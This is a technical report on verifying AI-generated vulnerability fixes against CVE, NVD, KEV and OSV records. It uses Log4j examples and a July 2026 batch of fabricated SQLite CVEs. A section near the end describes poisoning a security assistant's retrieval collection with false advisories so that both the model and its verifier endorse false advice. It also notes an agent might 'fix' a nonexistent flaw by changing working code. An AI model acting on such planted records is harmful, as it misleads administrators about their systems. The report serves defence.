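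A rejected CVE record stays on the list so that users know it is invalid, and a recommendation based on one counts as contradicted. An identifier with no record may be invented, or it may be a reserved number. The lookup service in RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup* has a section for "Ghost CVEs", identifiers that circulate in advisories, code snippets and social media posts. The verdict for an identifier with no record should be "not found", and the recommendation should wait until someone finds the vendor's advisory.

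A vulnerability may lack a severity score only because the CNA didn't provide one and NIST has not scheduled the record, so a missing score doesn't mean low risk. Software that sorts vulnerabilities by score and treats a blank as zero will put the unscored ones at the bottom of the list. A checker should store the score as unknown and base the priority on other evidence, such as whether the vulnerability has been exploited and whether the machine faces the internet. It should also save the NVD status with the result. The NVD website and API use different names for the same status, so "Enriched" on the website is "Analyzed" in the API.

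Attackers may be exploiting a flaw that is not in KEV. CISA adds a vulnerability only if it has an identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so a flaw that attackers are using before any remedy exists may not qualify. Entries can also come late. Apache disclosed CVE-2021-45046, a flaw in its Log4j software, in December 2021, but CISA did not add it to KEV until May 2023.

Some evidence of exploitation isn't public. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the EU's incident response teams (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A vendor and several governments could therefore know about an attack before any public catalogue lists it. ENISA, Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation publish their own catalogues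 of exploited vulnerabilities, which a checker can query when KEV has no entry.

A language model's guess can't fill gaps in the reference data used to check another model's claim, because two models can agree on something that doesn't exist, as with the shared package names in Churilov's test. Models may still be useful for prioritising vulnerabilities. Vincenzo Iozzo, who runs the security company SlashID, told SiliconANGLE that they are nearly good enough for organisations to do this themselves, with less need for enriched records.

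### When sources disagree

Sources often disagree, even where the NVD has a full entry. *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong et al., 2019) compared the NVD's version data with the text of CVE records and the reports linked from them, covering 78,296 CVE identifiers from 20 years. Only about 60% of the texts matched the NVD's versions exactly. Some NVD entries listed safe versions as vulnerable, and others omitted vulnerable versions.

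This doesn't mean that 40% of NVD entries were wrong, because the error may be in the linked report, and the software the researchers used to extract the versions made some mistakes. *Cleaning the NVD* (Anwar et al., 2020) reports further problems, including inconsistent names for the same vendor or product, which can prevent a match with an inventory. Both studies were done when NIST still tried to analyse every record.

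A checker needs rules for these conflicts before they arise. The following are a reasonable starting point:

- **Versions:** Prefer whoever built the installed copy, then the original maker, then OSV or GitHub, then the NVD. If two good sources still disagree about the first safe release, choose the later one.
- **Severity:** Use the CNA's score. If another credible score would change how quickly the organisation responds, plan around the higher one until a person has compared the ratings behind them.
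- **Exploitation:** Accept one credible report of an attack, however many catalogues have no entry.
- **Presence:** Prefer a direct query of the machine to the stored inventory.
- **Copies:** Count sources that repeat the same statement as one source.

Two reference sources for the Log4j recommendation conflict on version 2.15.0. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2021-44228 lists it as a patched release, but the description in the CVE record includes it among the affected versions. According to the description, 2.15.0 turned off the dangerous feature by default and 2.16.0 removed it completely. A program that checks the recommendation against GitHub's advisory will mark it as supported, while one that uses the CVE description will mark it as contradicted.

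The later release is the right choice here because the fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete in some configurations. Apache gave the remaining flaw its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. Someone who checked only the original vulnerability could have upgraded the billing server to 2.15.0 and left it exposed to the second. A checker should therefore look up all known flaws in the recommended version, as well as confirming that it fixes the original one. OSV allows this search by package and version. Apache fixed further flaws in later releases, so even 2.16.0 would not be the best target today.

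Choosing a source for severity scores is harder, because both the NVD and software makers can get them wrong. In 2023 the NVD gave a score of 9.8, near the top of the scale, to CVE-2020-19909, a bug that affected how long the download tool curl waits before retrying a failed download. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, objected that it was not a security problem, and the NVD later cut the score to 3.3. Software makers can also score a bug too low. Apache first gave CVE-2021-45046 a 3.7, as a flaw that could crash a program, then raised the score to 9.0 within days, after researchers showed that attackers could use it to run their own code.

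Always trusting the maker's score would have been right for curl and wrong for Log4j. Acting on the higher score would have made curl users rush unnecessarily, which is usually less harmful than leaving a critical flaw open. But the higher score for the Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-45046, was not available at first, so no rule for choosing between scores would have prevented the error on the first day. A checker has to look up scores again after the first check.

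NIST now rarely adds a second score, so conflicts of this kind will be less visible, but CNA scores will be no more accurate than before. Bos notes that CNAs differ in expertise, consistency and bias, and a company that scores its own product has a reason to choose a low number. Some rules still depend on NIST's score. According to Bos, FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, requires providers to use NIST's CVSS version 3 score, but about four in five of the new records he counted had no score from NIST.

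## When the reference record itself is false

Rules for choosing between sources work only if the flaw is real. In July 2026, MITRE published a batch of CVE records for flaws that did not exist. Many of the records were for SQLite, a small database engine that programmers build into web browsers, phone apps and many other programs. For almost four days, a checker that compared a recommendation with the official record could have approved urgent work on a nonexistent flaw.

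### From publication to withdrawal

The best-documented case is CVE-2026-51302, which MITRE published on 27 July. The record described a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, which can crash the program or let an attacker run code. A copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows "n/a" in the vendor, product and version fields, although the description named SQLite 3.41. The evidence for the flaw was an advisory in a newly created GitHub repository.

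The next day, Petr Khartskhaev, who handles SQLite reports for the Fedora Linux distribution, recognized that two related records were false. He called both reports "completely bogus" and closed the tickets, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* (Nair, 2026) and *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (Nair, 2026), less than five hours after a colleague opened them.

His finding did not stop the other records from spreading. About 75 minutes later, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre received the first severity score for CVE-2026-51302, according to the change log in NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). The score was apparently the 9.8 that appears in the history of OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). It came with labels of the kind CISA adds to CVE records, including one for a public proof of concept (a demonstration of the attack). That label doesn't mean anyone at CISA ran the demonstration.

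Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, then rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum. On the morning of 29 July the Dutch centre issued its own advisory, *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (NCSC-NL, 2026). The centre repeated the 10.0 rating and wrongly said that SQLite's developers had released updates to fix the flaw.

That afternoon SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, posted a warning. He wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that nobody had examined all the records, but a random sample had turned up no valid ones. The security company JFrog published its tests on 30 July. MITRE published another record from the batch the same day, according to the dates in Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*, and rejected the records on 31 July. The Dutch centre withdrew its advisory on 3 August. The German agency BSI reportedly did the same, but the evidence is an AI-generated Wiz page that relays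 another outlet's report.

According to Hipp, MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, pointed out in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that much of the system works this way. CNAs that assign CVE numbers for other people's software run on what he called the "honor system", because they often lack the money or the access to verify a report.

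### How JFrog tested the claims

Anyone can repeat JFrog's tests, because SQLite's source code is public. The researchers downloaded the official code for three releases, 3.41.0, 3.51.2 and 3.51.3. They compared each advisory with the code it described, then built the releases in isolated containers so that other software on the machine could not affect the results. Finally, they ran each advisory's SQL statements unchanged under AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory access by a program. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) gives detailed results for six records.

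| Record | What the advisory cited | What the source code showed | What the test input did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | A function in version 3.41 | Developers added the function in mid-2025 | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | A function in version 3.41 | Developers added the function in a later version | Stopped at a data format error |
| CVE-2026-51296 | Lines 3555 and 3575 of a file | The file has 2,706 lines | Stopped at a data format error |
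| CVE-2026-51303 | A fix in version 3.51.3 | The relevant file did not change between 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 | Failed as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | Two lines that delete data unsafely | One is a comment and the other requests memory | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51304 | A function with one argument, and later use of freed memory | The function takes two arguments, and the next line clears the pointer | Ran normally |

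The source inspection is stronger evidence than the failed inputs. Three of the six inputs stopped before they reached the code in question, and a researcher who has found a real flaw can still write a bad demonstration of it.

A function might also be missing because the reporter found a real flaw but wrote down the wrong version by mistake. Khartskhaev checked this for the two records he handled. Their line numbers matched the newest release, 3.53.4, so he read that code too. Each time the program released the memory, it left the function immediately, so it could not use that memory again.

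JFrog also audited all 55 advisories from the same GitHub account, including some about an image library and an audio decoder. It judged 54 to be complete fabrications, while the other described a real bug with unverified details. Berger gives evidence for only six, so readers have to trust JFrog's judgment on the rest.

The weakest evidence in the report comes from GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It classified all the advisories as AI-generated. Even if that is right, it doesn't make them false, since a researcher can find a real flaw and ask a model to write it up. According to a blog post by Vivian Voss, most of the fixes in SQLite release 3.53.4 were for bugs that AI had discovered. An organisation that discarded every report with AI-written text could have missed some of those bugs.

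SUSE, another Linux company, ran many of the records through Claude, which correctly identified them as fabricated, but Hipp doesn't report what information the model had. A result like this is a good reason to check the source code before closing the ticket.

### What a checker would have found

Suppose that on 30 July a model had recommended upgrading SQLite 3.41.0 on the billing server "to fix CVE-2026-51302, which is critical".

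| Check | Verdict on 30 July |
|---|---|
| The identifier has a published record | Supported |
| The record is about SQLite | Supported |
| Version 3.41.0 is affected | Supported by the NVD's product list |
| The flaw is critical | Supported by the 9.8 score |
| Another database lists the flaw | Supported |
| The server runs SQLite 3.41.0 | Supported, if the inventory lists it |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | Not found in KEV |
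| SQLite's own vulnerability page lists the flaw | Not found |
| The record links to a fix | Not found |
| SQLite's developers accept the report | Contradicted since 29 July |
| The cited function exists in 3.41.0 | Contradicted |

Any check that only compared the recommendation with a vulnerability database would have supported it. The first useful warning was that SQLite's own page had no matching entry, which takes seconds to look up. A checker that treated "not found" as harmless would have missed that warning.

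The lack of a fixed version in the record could also have caused trouble. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) gives 3.41.0 as the last affected version, which the OSV software took from a product identifier that listed only that release. A program could easily infer that the next release contained a fix, and so support upgrading to a version that nobody had proposed.

### Why the copies confirmed nothing

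By 29 July several databases and at least one government agency listed the flaw. Most of their descriptions contain the same grammatical mistake, "has a use-after-free vulnerability exists in", because they copied it from the CVE record. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026) is an automatic import of that text, made on the day of publication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) have the same wording. GitHub's advisory database also imports CVE records, and labels those its staff have not examined as unreviewed.

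The Dutch advisory used different wording but cited only Red Hat's page. The claim had therefore passed from one GitHub account to MITRE, then to Red Hat, then to a national agency, and none of them had yet published a test of the code.

The scores may not have been independent either. Berger writes that the NVD flagged the flaws as critical and that CISA agreed. But OpenCVE's history shows only one 9.8 score for CVE-2026-51302, and the NVD displays scores from other organisations, so one rating could have appeared in two places.

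A rough calculation shows why an analyst's endorsement is better evidence than a copy in another database. Suppose that 5% of new records from unknown submitters are false, and that an analyst who reads the code endorses 95% of the true records and 10% of the false ones. One endorsement cuts the chance that a record is false from 5% to about 0.6%. A second analyst's endorsement, made independently, cuts it to about 0.06%. If a database copies every record, its copy doesn't help separate true records from false ones, so the chance stays at 5% even if ten such databases have the record.

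An organisation counts as a second source only if it has done something that could have shown the claim to be false, such as reading the code or running the test. Red Hat eventually did this, and its *CVE-2026-51300* reports an independent analysis of the affected versions and concludes that the company's products were not vulnerable. A checker can detect many copies of a claim automatically by comparing their wording and tracing their references to the origin.

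Berger partly blames NIST's reduced enrichment for letting the records through, but even a fully enriched NVD entry would not have shown that anyone had reproduced the flaw.

### Corroboration tests, cheapest first

A checker can begin with tests that take seconds and go further only when the record is new, the source is unfamiliar and the proposed change would take a lot of work. It doesn't need to reproduce every vulnerability.

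The software maker may have commented on the record on the project's security page, in its release notes or on its forum. If the maker is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the record also shows whether the maker assigned the number. SQLite's developers are not a CNA, and Hipp said that joining involves too much process, so outsiders request the numbers for both true and false SQLite reports. A general statement from the maker is not enough to dismiss a particular record. Hipp advised readers to assume that new SQLite CVEs were probably fake, but Mageia's *Updated sqlite3 packages fix security vulnerabilities* (2026), issued the day before his advice, covers two other recent SQLite records that cite specific changes in SQLite's own code.

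One way to test a record is to follow its link to the change that supposedly repaired the flaw, and confirm that the change is in the project's official repository and alters the relevant file. CVE-2026-51303 would have failed this test. A missing link is weaker evidence that the record is false, because a newly disclosed flaw may not have a fix yet.

One check is whether the record's product, versions and score match its description. A contradiction is more informative than an empty field, which is only weak evidence that a record is false. A commenter on Hipp's notice says that MITRE often enters "n/a" for affected products. An earlier MITRE record for a SQLite flaw, republished by CIRCL, also has "n/a" as its weakness type, but it links to SQLite's forum and to a specific code change.

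A program can check in seconds whether the cited code exists by downloading the named release and searching it for the function and line numbers. Among JFrog's six cases, searching for function names would have exposed two, and comparing the line numbers with the length of the file would have exposed a third. Comparing the releases before and after the supposed fix in CVE-2026-51303 would have exposed a fourth. The other two cite code that exists, so someone had to read it, and a more careful forger could cite real code every time.

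A security team can check a reported bug by building the named version and running the supplied input on a disposable machine. The machine needs to be cut off from the company network because attackers sometimes disguise malware as a proof of concept. A crash that AddressSanitizer confirms is strong evidence of a real bug. A run without a crash is weaker evidence that there is no bug, for the same reasons that apply to JFrog's tests.

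Berger told The Next Web for *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* that inventing a convincing advisory now takes almost no effort, while checking one is as much work as ever. That is true of full reproduction, but one person's refutation can save everyone else the work if they hear about it. Khartskhaev's finding was public on 28 July, in a Fedora ticket that a vulnerability scanner would not normally read.

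### Acting before the doubt is settled

An organisation may have to decide before these tests are finished. If the record is true, it will have to make the change anyway, so acting early wastes money only if the record is false. Waiting costs money if the record is true and an attacker gets in first. It is therefore worth acting immediately when

(1 − p) × C < V + p × h × L

Here p is the probability that the record is true, and C is the cost of the change, including testing, downtime and the risk of breaking something. V is the cost of verification, h is the chance of a successful attack during the wait, and L is the loss from that attack.

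Suppose, for illustration, that a record has a 50% chance of being true. Verifying it takes two days and costs $100 in staff time. If the record is true, there is a 0.1% chance of an attack in that time, which would cost $500,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $100 + (50% × 0.1% × $500,000) = $350. If the upgrade would cost $5,000 because the billing system needs testing and an evening offline, the expected waste from upgrading on a false record is 50% × $5,000 = $2,500, and the organisation should wait. If it is a routine update that costs $200, the expected waste is $100, and the organisation should go ahead.

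If credible reports of attacks raise h to 5%, waiting costs $12,600 and even the expensive upgrade is worth doing. Such reports also make it more likely that the flaw is real. The severity score does not measure whether the record is true, so a 10.0 alone is not a reason to cut verification short. Exposure also matters, because the supposed SQLite attack required someone to submit a malicious SQL statement, and many programs that contain SQLite never accept SQL from outsiders.

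An upgrade can go ahead while the record is still in doubt if it is a supported release from the software's maker or distributor, passes the usual tests, causes no significant downtime and is easy to reverse. Someone who updated SQLite in late July because of a false record might have gained a real fix, such as those in Mageia's update. The ticket should record the upgrade as routine maintenance, because writing "fixed CVE-2026-51302" would add the false claim to the organisation's own data.

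A patch that an AI agent writes for the supposed flaw does not qualify. Berger warns that an agent might search for a vulnerable function that doesn't exist and then change working code. A download linked from the unverified advisory doesn't qualify either, since whoever invented the flaw may also have supplied the download.

### After a record is rejected or disputed

MITRE's rejection corrected the official record on 31 July, but many copies remained wrong:

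- **OpenCVE:** After the rejection, the page for CVE-2026-51302 still had "10.0 Critical" at the top, above a description that told readers not to use the record. The order of its history suggests that the 10.0 replaced the 9.8 after the rejection, so the displayed severity went up.
- **OSV:** The data in OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), last modified on 1 August, still contained the original description and had no withdrawal marker.
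- **NCSC-NL:** The text of the NCSC-NL advisory explains that a language model had probably invented the flaw. The fields that software reads still list SQLite as "known_affected", with a score of 10.0.
- **SUSE:** On 1 August its data still rated one of the rejected flaws "important", as CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) shows.
- **Red Hat:** On 4 August its data for another rejected flaw counted four products as fixed and one as affected, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026).

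A checker should therefore read the status field in the CVE List and let a rejection there override any copy of the record. It should do this when it first receives the recommendation and again just before anyone makes the change. An upgrade approved on 30 July and scheduled for 1 August would have passed the first check and failed the second.

A rejected record may still describe a real flaw. A CNA may reject a record as a duplicate when the flaw has another number, so the checker should read the reason and follow any replacement identifier. The SQLite notices listed no replacement, and the reason given was that the flaw "was not a security issue". However, JFrog had found one real bug among the 55 advisories, so a mass rejection could have removed a true record along with the false ones.

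A disputed record is different because it stays published while the parties disagree. The checker should mark the record's claims as unsettled, apply the corroboration tests, and use the cost comparison to decide what to do in the meantime. If the checker treated every dispute as a rejection, a software maker could remove a real flaw from the work queue by objecting to it.

When a record changes status, the organisation also needs to find the work that depended on it. This is easy only if each recommendation was stored with its identifiers and the evidence for each claim. Staff can cancel pending changes and remove custom patches or workarounds that are no longer needed. They should usually leave a sound upgrade in place, because reversing it would be a second needless change.

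### False documents in a retrieval collection

Many security assistants answer from advisories they retrieve from a stored collection, not from memory. If the collection includes the old OSV entry, a model can summarise it faithfully and still give false advice. A verifier model that searches the same collection will find the same entry and confirm the advice. An attacker could exploit this because, as Berger notes, virtually anyone can submit a vulnerability through MITRE's public form.

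Each stored document should have a source, a retrieval date and a current status. When a CNA rejects a record, the system should replace every copy with a short rejection notice. If it only deletes them, the model may still retrieve the claim from a news story or an old ticket, with nothing to show that the record was rejected. Cached answers and summaries need the same treatment. The final check should query the live CVE List and the software maker's pages, not the collection the model used to write its advice.

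## Checking a recommendation step by step

A program can test a recommendation with nine lookup checks, starting with the model's own output and ending with the organisation's systems and rules. In each check, the program compares a claim with a reference source by fixed rules, and no model judges the result. If the verdict is "supported", the program goes on to the next step. The table gives the response to the other two verdicts.

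| Step | Catches | Misses | If contradicted | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structured fields | Missing or malformed claims | Well-formed false values | Reject the output | Ask the model for the missing field |
| 2. Identifier | Invented and rejected numbers | False records that are still published | Block | Hold and look for the maker's advisory |
| 3. Product and package | A real number attached to the wrong software | Renamed copies | Block | Hold until a person matches the names |
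| 4. Installed version | Needless upgrades | Errors in the published range | Close as not affected | Hold and ask whoever built the copy |
| 5. Proposed version | Invented versions, wrong branches | Other flaws in the release | Block and look for the right release | Hold |
| 6. Flaws in the proposed version | Incomplete fixes, outdated releases | Flaws that nobody has published | Block and try a later release | Query a second source |
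| 7. Severity and exploitation | Exaggerated or outdated urgency | Attacks that nobody has reported | Correct the deadline | Treat as unknown |
| 8. Presence and exposure | Advice for the wrong machine | Copies that the search can't see | Close for that machine | Search the machine by hand |
| 9. Permission | Changes that policy forbids | Permitted changes that do damage | Block or reschedule | Ask the system's owner |

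The example is still the advice to "upgrade log4j-core to 2.15.0 on the billing server to fix CVE-2021-44228, which is critical and being exploited". Suppose the server has Java 17 and log4j-core 2.14.1, which the billing application's developers downloaded from Maven Central.

### Steps 1 and 2: fields and identifier

Step 1 makes the model fill in a form instead of writing a paragraph.

```
action:            upgrade
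host:              billing-01
cve:               CVE-2021-44228
package:           org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core
proposed_version:  2.15.0
severity:          critical
exploited:         true
```

The program rejects the output if the action is not on a fixed list or the identifier has the wrong format. The schema has no field for the installed version because the inventory supplies it. Arifin and colleagues use a similar schema, which also requires each record to include the source of its data. The system in *A Zero-Touch Vulnerability Remediation Framework* (2026) converts scanner findings into structured data before passing them to a model.

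The administrator who makes the change has to work from the same fields that the program checked. Otherwise the program could approve one change in the fields while the administrator reads a paragraph that recommends another. The simplest way to prevent this is to generate the paragraph from the fields after the program has checked them.

Step 2 looks up the identifier in the CVE List.

```
record = cve_list.get(cve)
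if the lookup failed:                retry, then NOT_FOUND
if record.state is "rejected":       CONTRADICTED
if no record, or only reserved:      NOT_FOUND
if the record has a "disputed" tag:  NOT_FOUND, reason "disputed"
otherwise:                           SUPPORTED
```

A checker must not treat a network error as a missing record, or every outage will look like a burst of invented identifiers. If a CVE number is reserved but its details are not yet published, the checker should hold the recommendation and try again later. For example, Apache reserved CVE-2026-34477 for another Log4j flaw on 28 March 2026 and published the details on 10 April, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34477* (2026).

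CVE-2021-44228 has a published record, so the Log4j recommendation passes both steps. A newer record from an unfamiliar source would need the corroboration tests for suspicious records before the check could continue.

### Steps 3 and 4: names and version ranges

A real identifier is no use if it belongs to different software, so step 3 compares the package named in the form with the packages listed in the record.

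```
if package is in record.packages, or in the reviewed aliases:  SUPPORTED
if the record covers only other components:                    CONTRADICTED
otherwise:                                                     NOT_FOUND
```

The comparison has to be exact. According to Apache's *Security* page, CVE-2021-44228 affects log4j-core but not applications that use only its companion, log4j-api. A checker that searched for "log4j" would flag both libraries. The same page covers Log4net and Log4cxx, separate libraries for other programming languages with their own version numbers.

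Reference sources don't always use the same package name. Apache lists CVE-2026-34479 under log4j-1.2-api, a bridge for programs written for the older Log4j 1, but *Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output* (2026), an entry in the security company Snyk's database, lists it under log4j-core. A checker that relied on Snyk would raise a false alarm on a server that has log4j-core but not the bridge. Root (2026), a company that patches old releases itself, distributes its copies as io.root.org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core, so a checker that required an exact name match would miss them.

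A human-reviewed alias list matches package names better than approximate text matching does. Debian calls its Log4j 2 package apache-log4j2 and its Log4j 1 package apache-log4j1.2, and a program that accepts near matches could easily confuse them. Package URLs also help because they include the software's origin. The URL for a Debian copy starts with "pkg:deb/debian/", and the URL for a Maven Central copy starts with "pkg:maven/".

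Step 4 tests whether the installed version is in the affected range.

```
ranges = affected ranges from whoever built the installed copy
if no usable range, or the version is unreadable:  NOT_FOUND
if the installed version is inside any range:      SUPPORTED
otherwise:                                         CONTRADICTED
```

Apache lists three affected ranges for CVE-2021-44228, shown here with the newest first:

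| First affected version | First repaired version |
|---|---|
| 2.13.0 | 2.15.0 |
| 2.4 | 2.12.2 |
| 2.0-beta9 | 2.3.1 |

The billing server's version, 2.14.1, is in the newest range, so the claim is supported. Apache writes that range as [2.13.0, 2.15.0), where the square bracket means 2.13.0 is included and the round bracket means 2.15.0 is not. Apache lists three ranges because it also fixed older branches for people still using Java 6 or 7. A test for "lower than 2.15.0" would therefore wrongly flag 2.3.1, which has the fix even though 2.12.1 does not.

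Programs also have to put versions in the right order. A text comparison puts "2.9" after "2.14" because 9 is greater than 1, although 2.9 is the earlier version. Test releases come before the final release, so 2.0-beta9 is older than 2.0. In Debian versions, a tilde sorts before everything else, even the end of the version, so 2.17.1-1~deb11u2 is lower than 2.17.1-1. Using each ecosystem's own comparison library is safer than writing one.

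The highest version number isn't always the best choice. Log4j's highest is 3.0.0-beta3, a test release with several of the flaws Apache fixed in version 2.25.4.

### Steps 5 and 6: the proposed release

Step 5 asks whether the proposed version is a real fix that this server can use.

```
if version is not in the registry:                   CONTRADICTED
if version does not suit the host's platform:        CONTRADICTED
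if no source gives an affected range for the flaw:   NOT_FOUND
if version is inside the flaw's affected range:      CONTRADICTED
otherwise:                                           SUPPORTED
```

Version 2.15.0 passes. It exists, runs on Java 8 and later, and Apache lists it as the fix for CVE-2021-44228 on those versions of Java. For this flaw, the correct version would have been 2.12.2 on a Java 7 server and 2.3.1 on a Java 6 server.

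A registry that keeps old versions will still confirm that a release exists after its maker has stopped distributing it. For example, a lifecycle record on a test server (Apache, 2026) gives 2 July 2026 as the end of distribution for Log4j 2.26.0, less than two months after its release.

Step 6 searches for all known flaws in the proposed version, not just the one in the recommendation.

```
flaws = known flaws in package at proposed_version
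if the source does not cover the package:       NOT_FOUND
if any flaw is above the accepted level:        CONTRADICTED
otherwise:                                      SUPPORTED
```

Version 2.15.0 fails this step because its incomplete fix left the flaw CVE-2021-45046 open. Apache has now published six flaws that affect log4j-core 2.15.0.

| Flaw in 2.15.0 | Apache's score | Fix for Java 8 and later | Fix for Java 7 | Fix for Java 6 |
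|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-45046 | 9.0 | 2.16.0 | 2.12.3 | 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2021-45105 | 5.9 | 2.17.0 | 2.12.3 | 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2021-44832 | 6.6 | 2.17.1 | 2.12.4 | 2.3.2 |
| CVE-2025-68161 | 6.3 | 2.25.3 | None listed | None listed |
| CVE-2026-34477 | 6.3 | 2.25.4 | None listed | Not affected |
| CVE-2026-34480 | 6.9 | 2.25.4 | None listed | None listed |

Apache's pages conflict on which release fixes CVE-2021-44832. The security page gives 2.17.0, but Apache's release notice, *Important*, lists 2.17.0 as vulnerable and 2.17.1 as fixed. This report uses the fixes listed in the notice. The notice agrees with the changelog in Launchpad's *apache-log4j2 2.17.1-1~deb11u1 source package in Debian* (2022), which says Debian's developers moved to 2.17.1 to fix this flaw.

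Version 2.25.4 would be enough for log4j-core alone, but log4j-core needs log4j-api to work. *CVE-2026-49844* (Karwasz, 2026) describes a flaw in log4j-api that Apache fixed in 2.25.5 and 2.26.1. Apache's *Download* page lists 2.26.1 as the latest release, and its release catalogue marks the 2.25 line as long-term support. Both fixed versions pass step 6. The checker should therefore block 2.15.0, suggest upgrading both components to 2.25.5 or 2.26.1, and run steps 5 and 6 again on the new proposal.

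A pass at step 6 means only that nobody has published a flaw there. A staging copy of Apache's *Security* page from 24 November 2026 has no newer entry for the Java version of Log4j. However, Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* discusses a reported way of running code through Log4j, to which Sonatype has given its own number, sonatype-2026-006746. A search by CVE number alone would not find an entry like that.

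Log4j shows why this step is worth running every time. Apache's 2021 fix was incomplete, and so was the one in 2.25.3 (Karwasz, 2026, *CVE-2026-34477*). Release 2.25.4 then left part of another flaw open, so log4j-api needed a further update.

Requiring a release with no known flaws can backfire. No official release of log4j-core for Java 7 meets that requirement. A checker that rejected 2.12.4 for its medium-severity flaws would leave a Java 7 server with a flaw that Apache scores at 10.0. It is better to reject a flawed release only when a cleaner one is available for that platform. On Java 7, a person can accept 2.12.4 as a temporary improvement while the team plans a move to a newer Java.

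### Steps 7 to 9: urgency, exposure and permission

Step 7 checks how urgent the problem is.

```
severity:   compare the claimed band with the CNA's score
exploited:  SUPPORTED if KEV or a credible report confirms an attack
            NOT_FOUND if there are only attempts, or no reports
```

Both claims about CVE-2021-44228 are supported, since Apache scores it 10.0 and CISA lists it in KEV. Newer flaws are often less clear. Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938), a flaw in Java itself, became public in November 2026. Oracle scored it 8.1 (high), while Calif, the company that found it, scored it 9.2 (critical), according to Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026). Oracle used CVSS 3.1 and Calif used CVSS 4.0, so the checker should store the CVSS version with the score.

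The word "exploited" is just as ambiguous. Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reports attempts but no confirmed successful attacks, although the article's browser-tab title includes the words "Exploited in the Wild". A model that read only that title could easily overstate the evidence. The checker should change the claim to "attackers are trying to exploit it", which may still be a good reason to hurry.

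An error at step 7 should change the deadline, not cancel a valid repair. The handling of low-scoring flaws also matters. Arifin and colleagues filter out every flaw scored below 7.0 and show KEV status to the analyst only as extra information. That filter would have dropped CVE-2021-45046 on its first day, when Apache still scored it at 3.7.

Step 4 relied on the stored inventory. Step 8 searches the machine itself, shortly before the change.

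```
copies = search the host for package, including inside other archives
if copies match the inventory:                  SUPPORTED
if no copies, and the search was complete:      CONTRADICTED
otherwise:                                      NOT_FOUND
```

Java applications often pack their libraries into one large archive, so the search has to look inside it. The search may also find a second copy of the library that belongs to another program, and upgrading the billing application would not fix that copy. After the upgrade, the application needs a restart, because a running Java program can keep using the old code.

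The conditions for exposure differ by flaw. To exploit CVE-2021-44228, an attacker has to get text into the log, which is easy on a billing server that logs customers' web requests. Java4Shell's faulty code runs only on processors with AVX-512 VBMI instructions, according to VulnCheck researchers quoted by Help Net Security, so the billing server's Java 17 could have the flaw and still be safe from it on older hardware. Few inventories are likely to record processor features, so the checker may have to query the host for them.

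The last step compares the action with the organisation's change policy.

```
rule = change_policy.match(action, host, time)
if no rule matches:     NOT_FOUND
if the rule forbids it: CONTRADICTED
otherwise:              SUPPORTED
```

The policy needs to be stored where the model can't edit it. It might allow library upgrades on the billing server on weeknights, but not during the month-end invoice run, and only if there is a tested way to restore the old version. If the Log4j upgrade meets these conditions tonight, the recommendation passes every step except step 6.

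### When the version number gives a false alarm

Suppose a model generates the recommendation "Upgrade log4j-core to 2.25.3 on the archive server to fix CVE-2025-68161". In affected versions, Log4j doesn't check that a security certificate belongs to the log server it is sending data to, so an attacker on the network could intercept the logs. Apache fixed this in 2.25.3. The archive server runs Debian 11 with version 2.17.1-1~deb11u2 of the Log4j package.

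A checker that compares 2.17.1 with 2.25.3 will report the server as vulnerable. But *DLA-4444-1* shows that Debian backported the fix. The patched and unpatched packages visibly differ only in the last digit of the version.

| Installed package | Result of comparing it with 2.25.3 | Debian's status |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 11, 2.17.1-1~deb11u1 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Debian 11, 2.17.1-1~deb11u2 | Vulnerable | Fixed |
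| Debian 12 and 13, 2.19.0-2 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Debian's *apache-log4j2* page lists the status of the newer releases. A server running Debian 12 has a higher version of Log4j than the archive server but lacks the fix. The checker therefore needs the version range for the exact Debian release, which OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2025-68161* also gives in machine-readable form.

With the right range, the recommendation fails step 4 because the server already has the fix. It would also have failed step 5 because 2.25.3 is not a Debian 11 package, and an administrator who installed it by hand would have to maintain it without Debian's updates. The recommendation would have failed step 6 as well, since CVE-2026-34477 affects 2.25.3.

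This answer covers only the copy that Debian supplied. If an application on the same server has its own log4j-core from Maven Central, Debian's update doesn't update that copy, and Apache's range applies. A checker can tell the two apart by looking up in the package manager which package owns the file.

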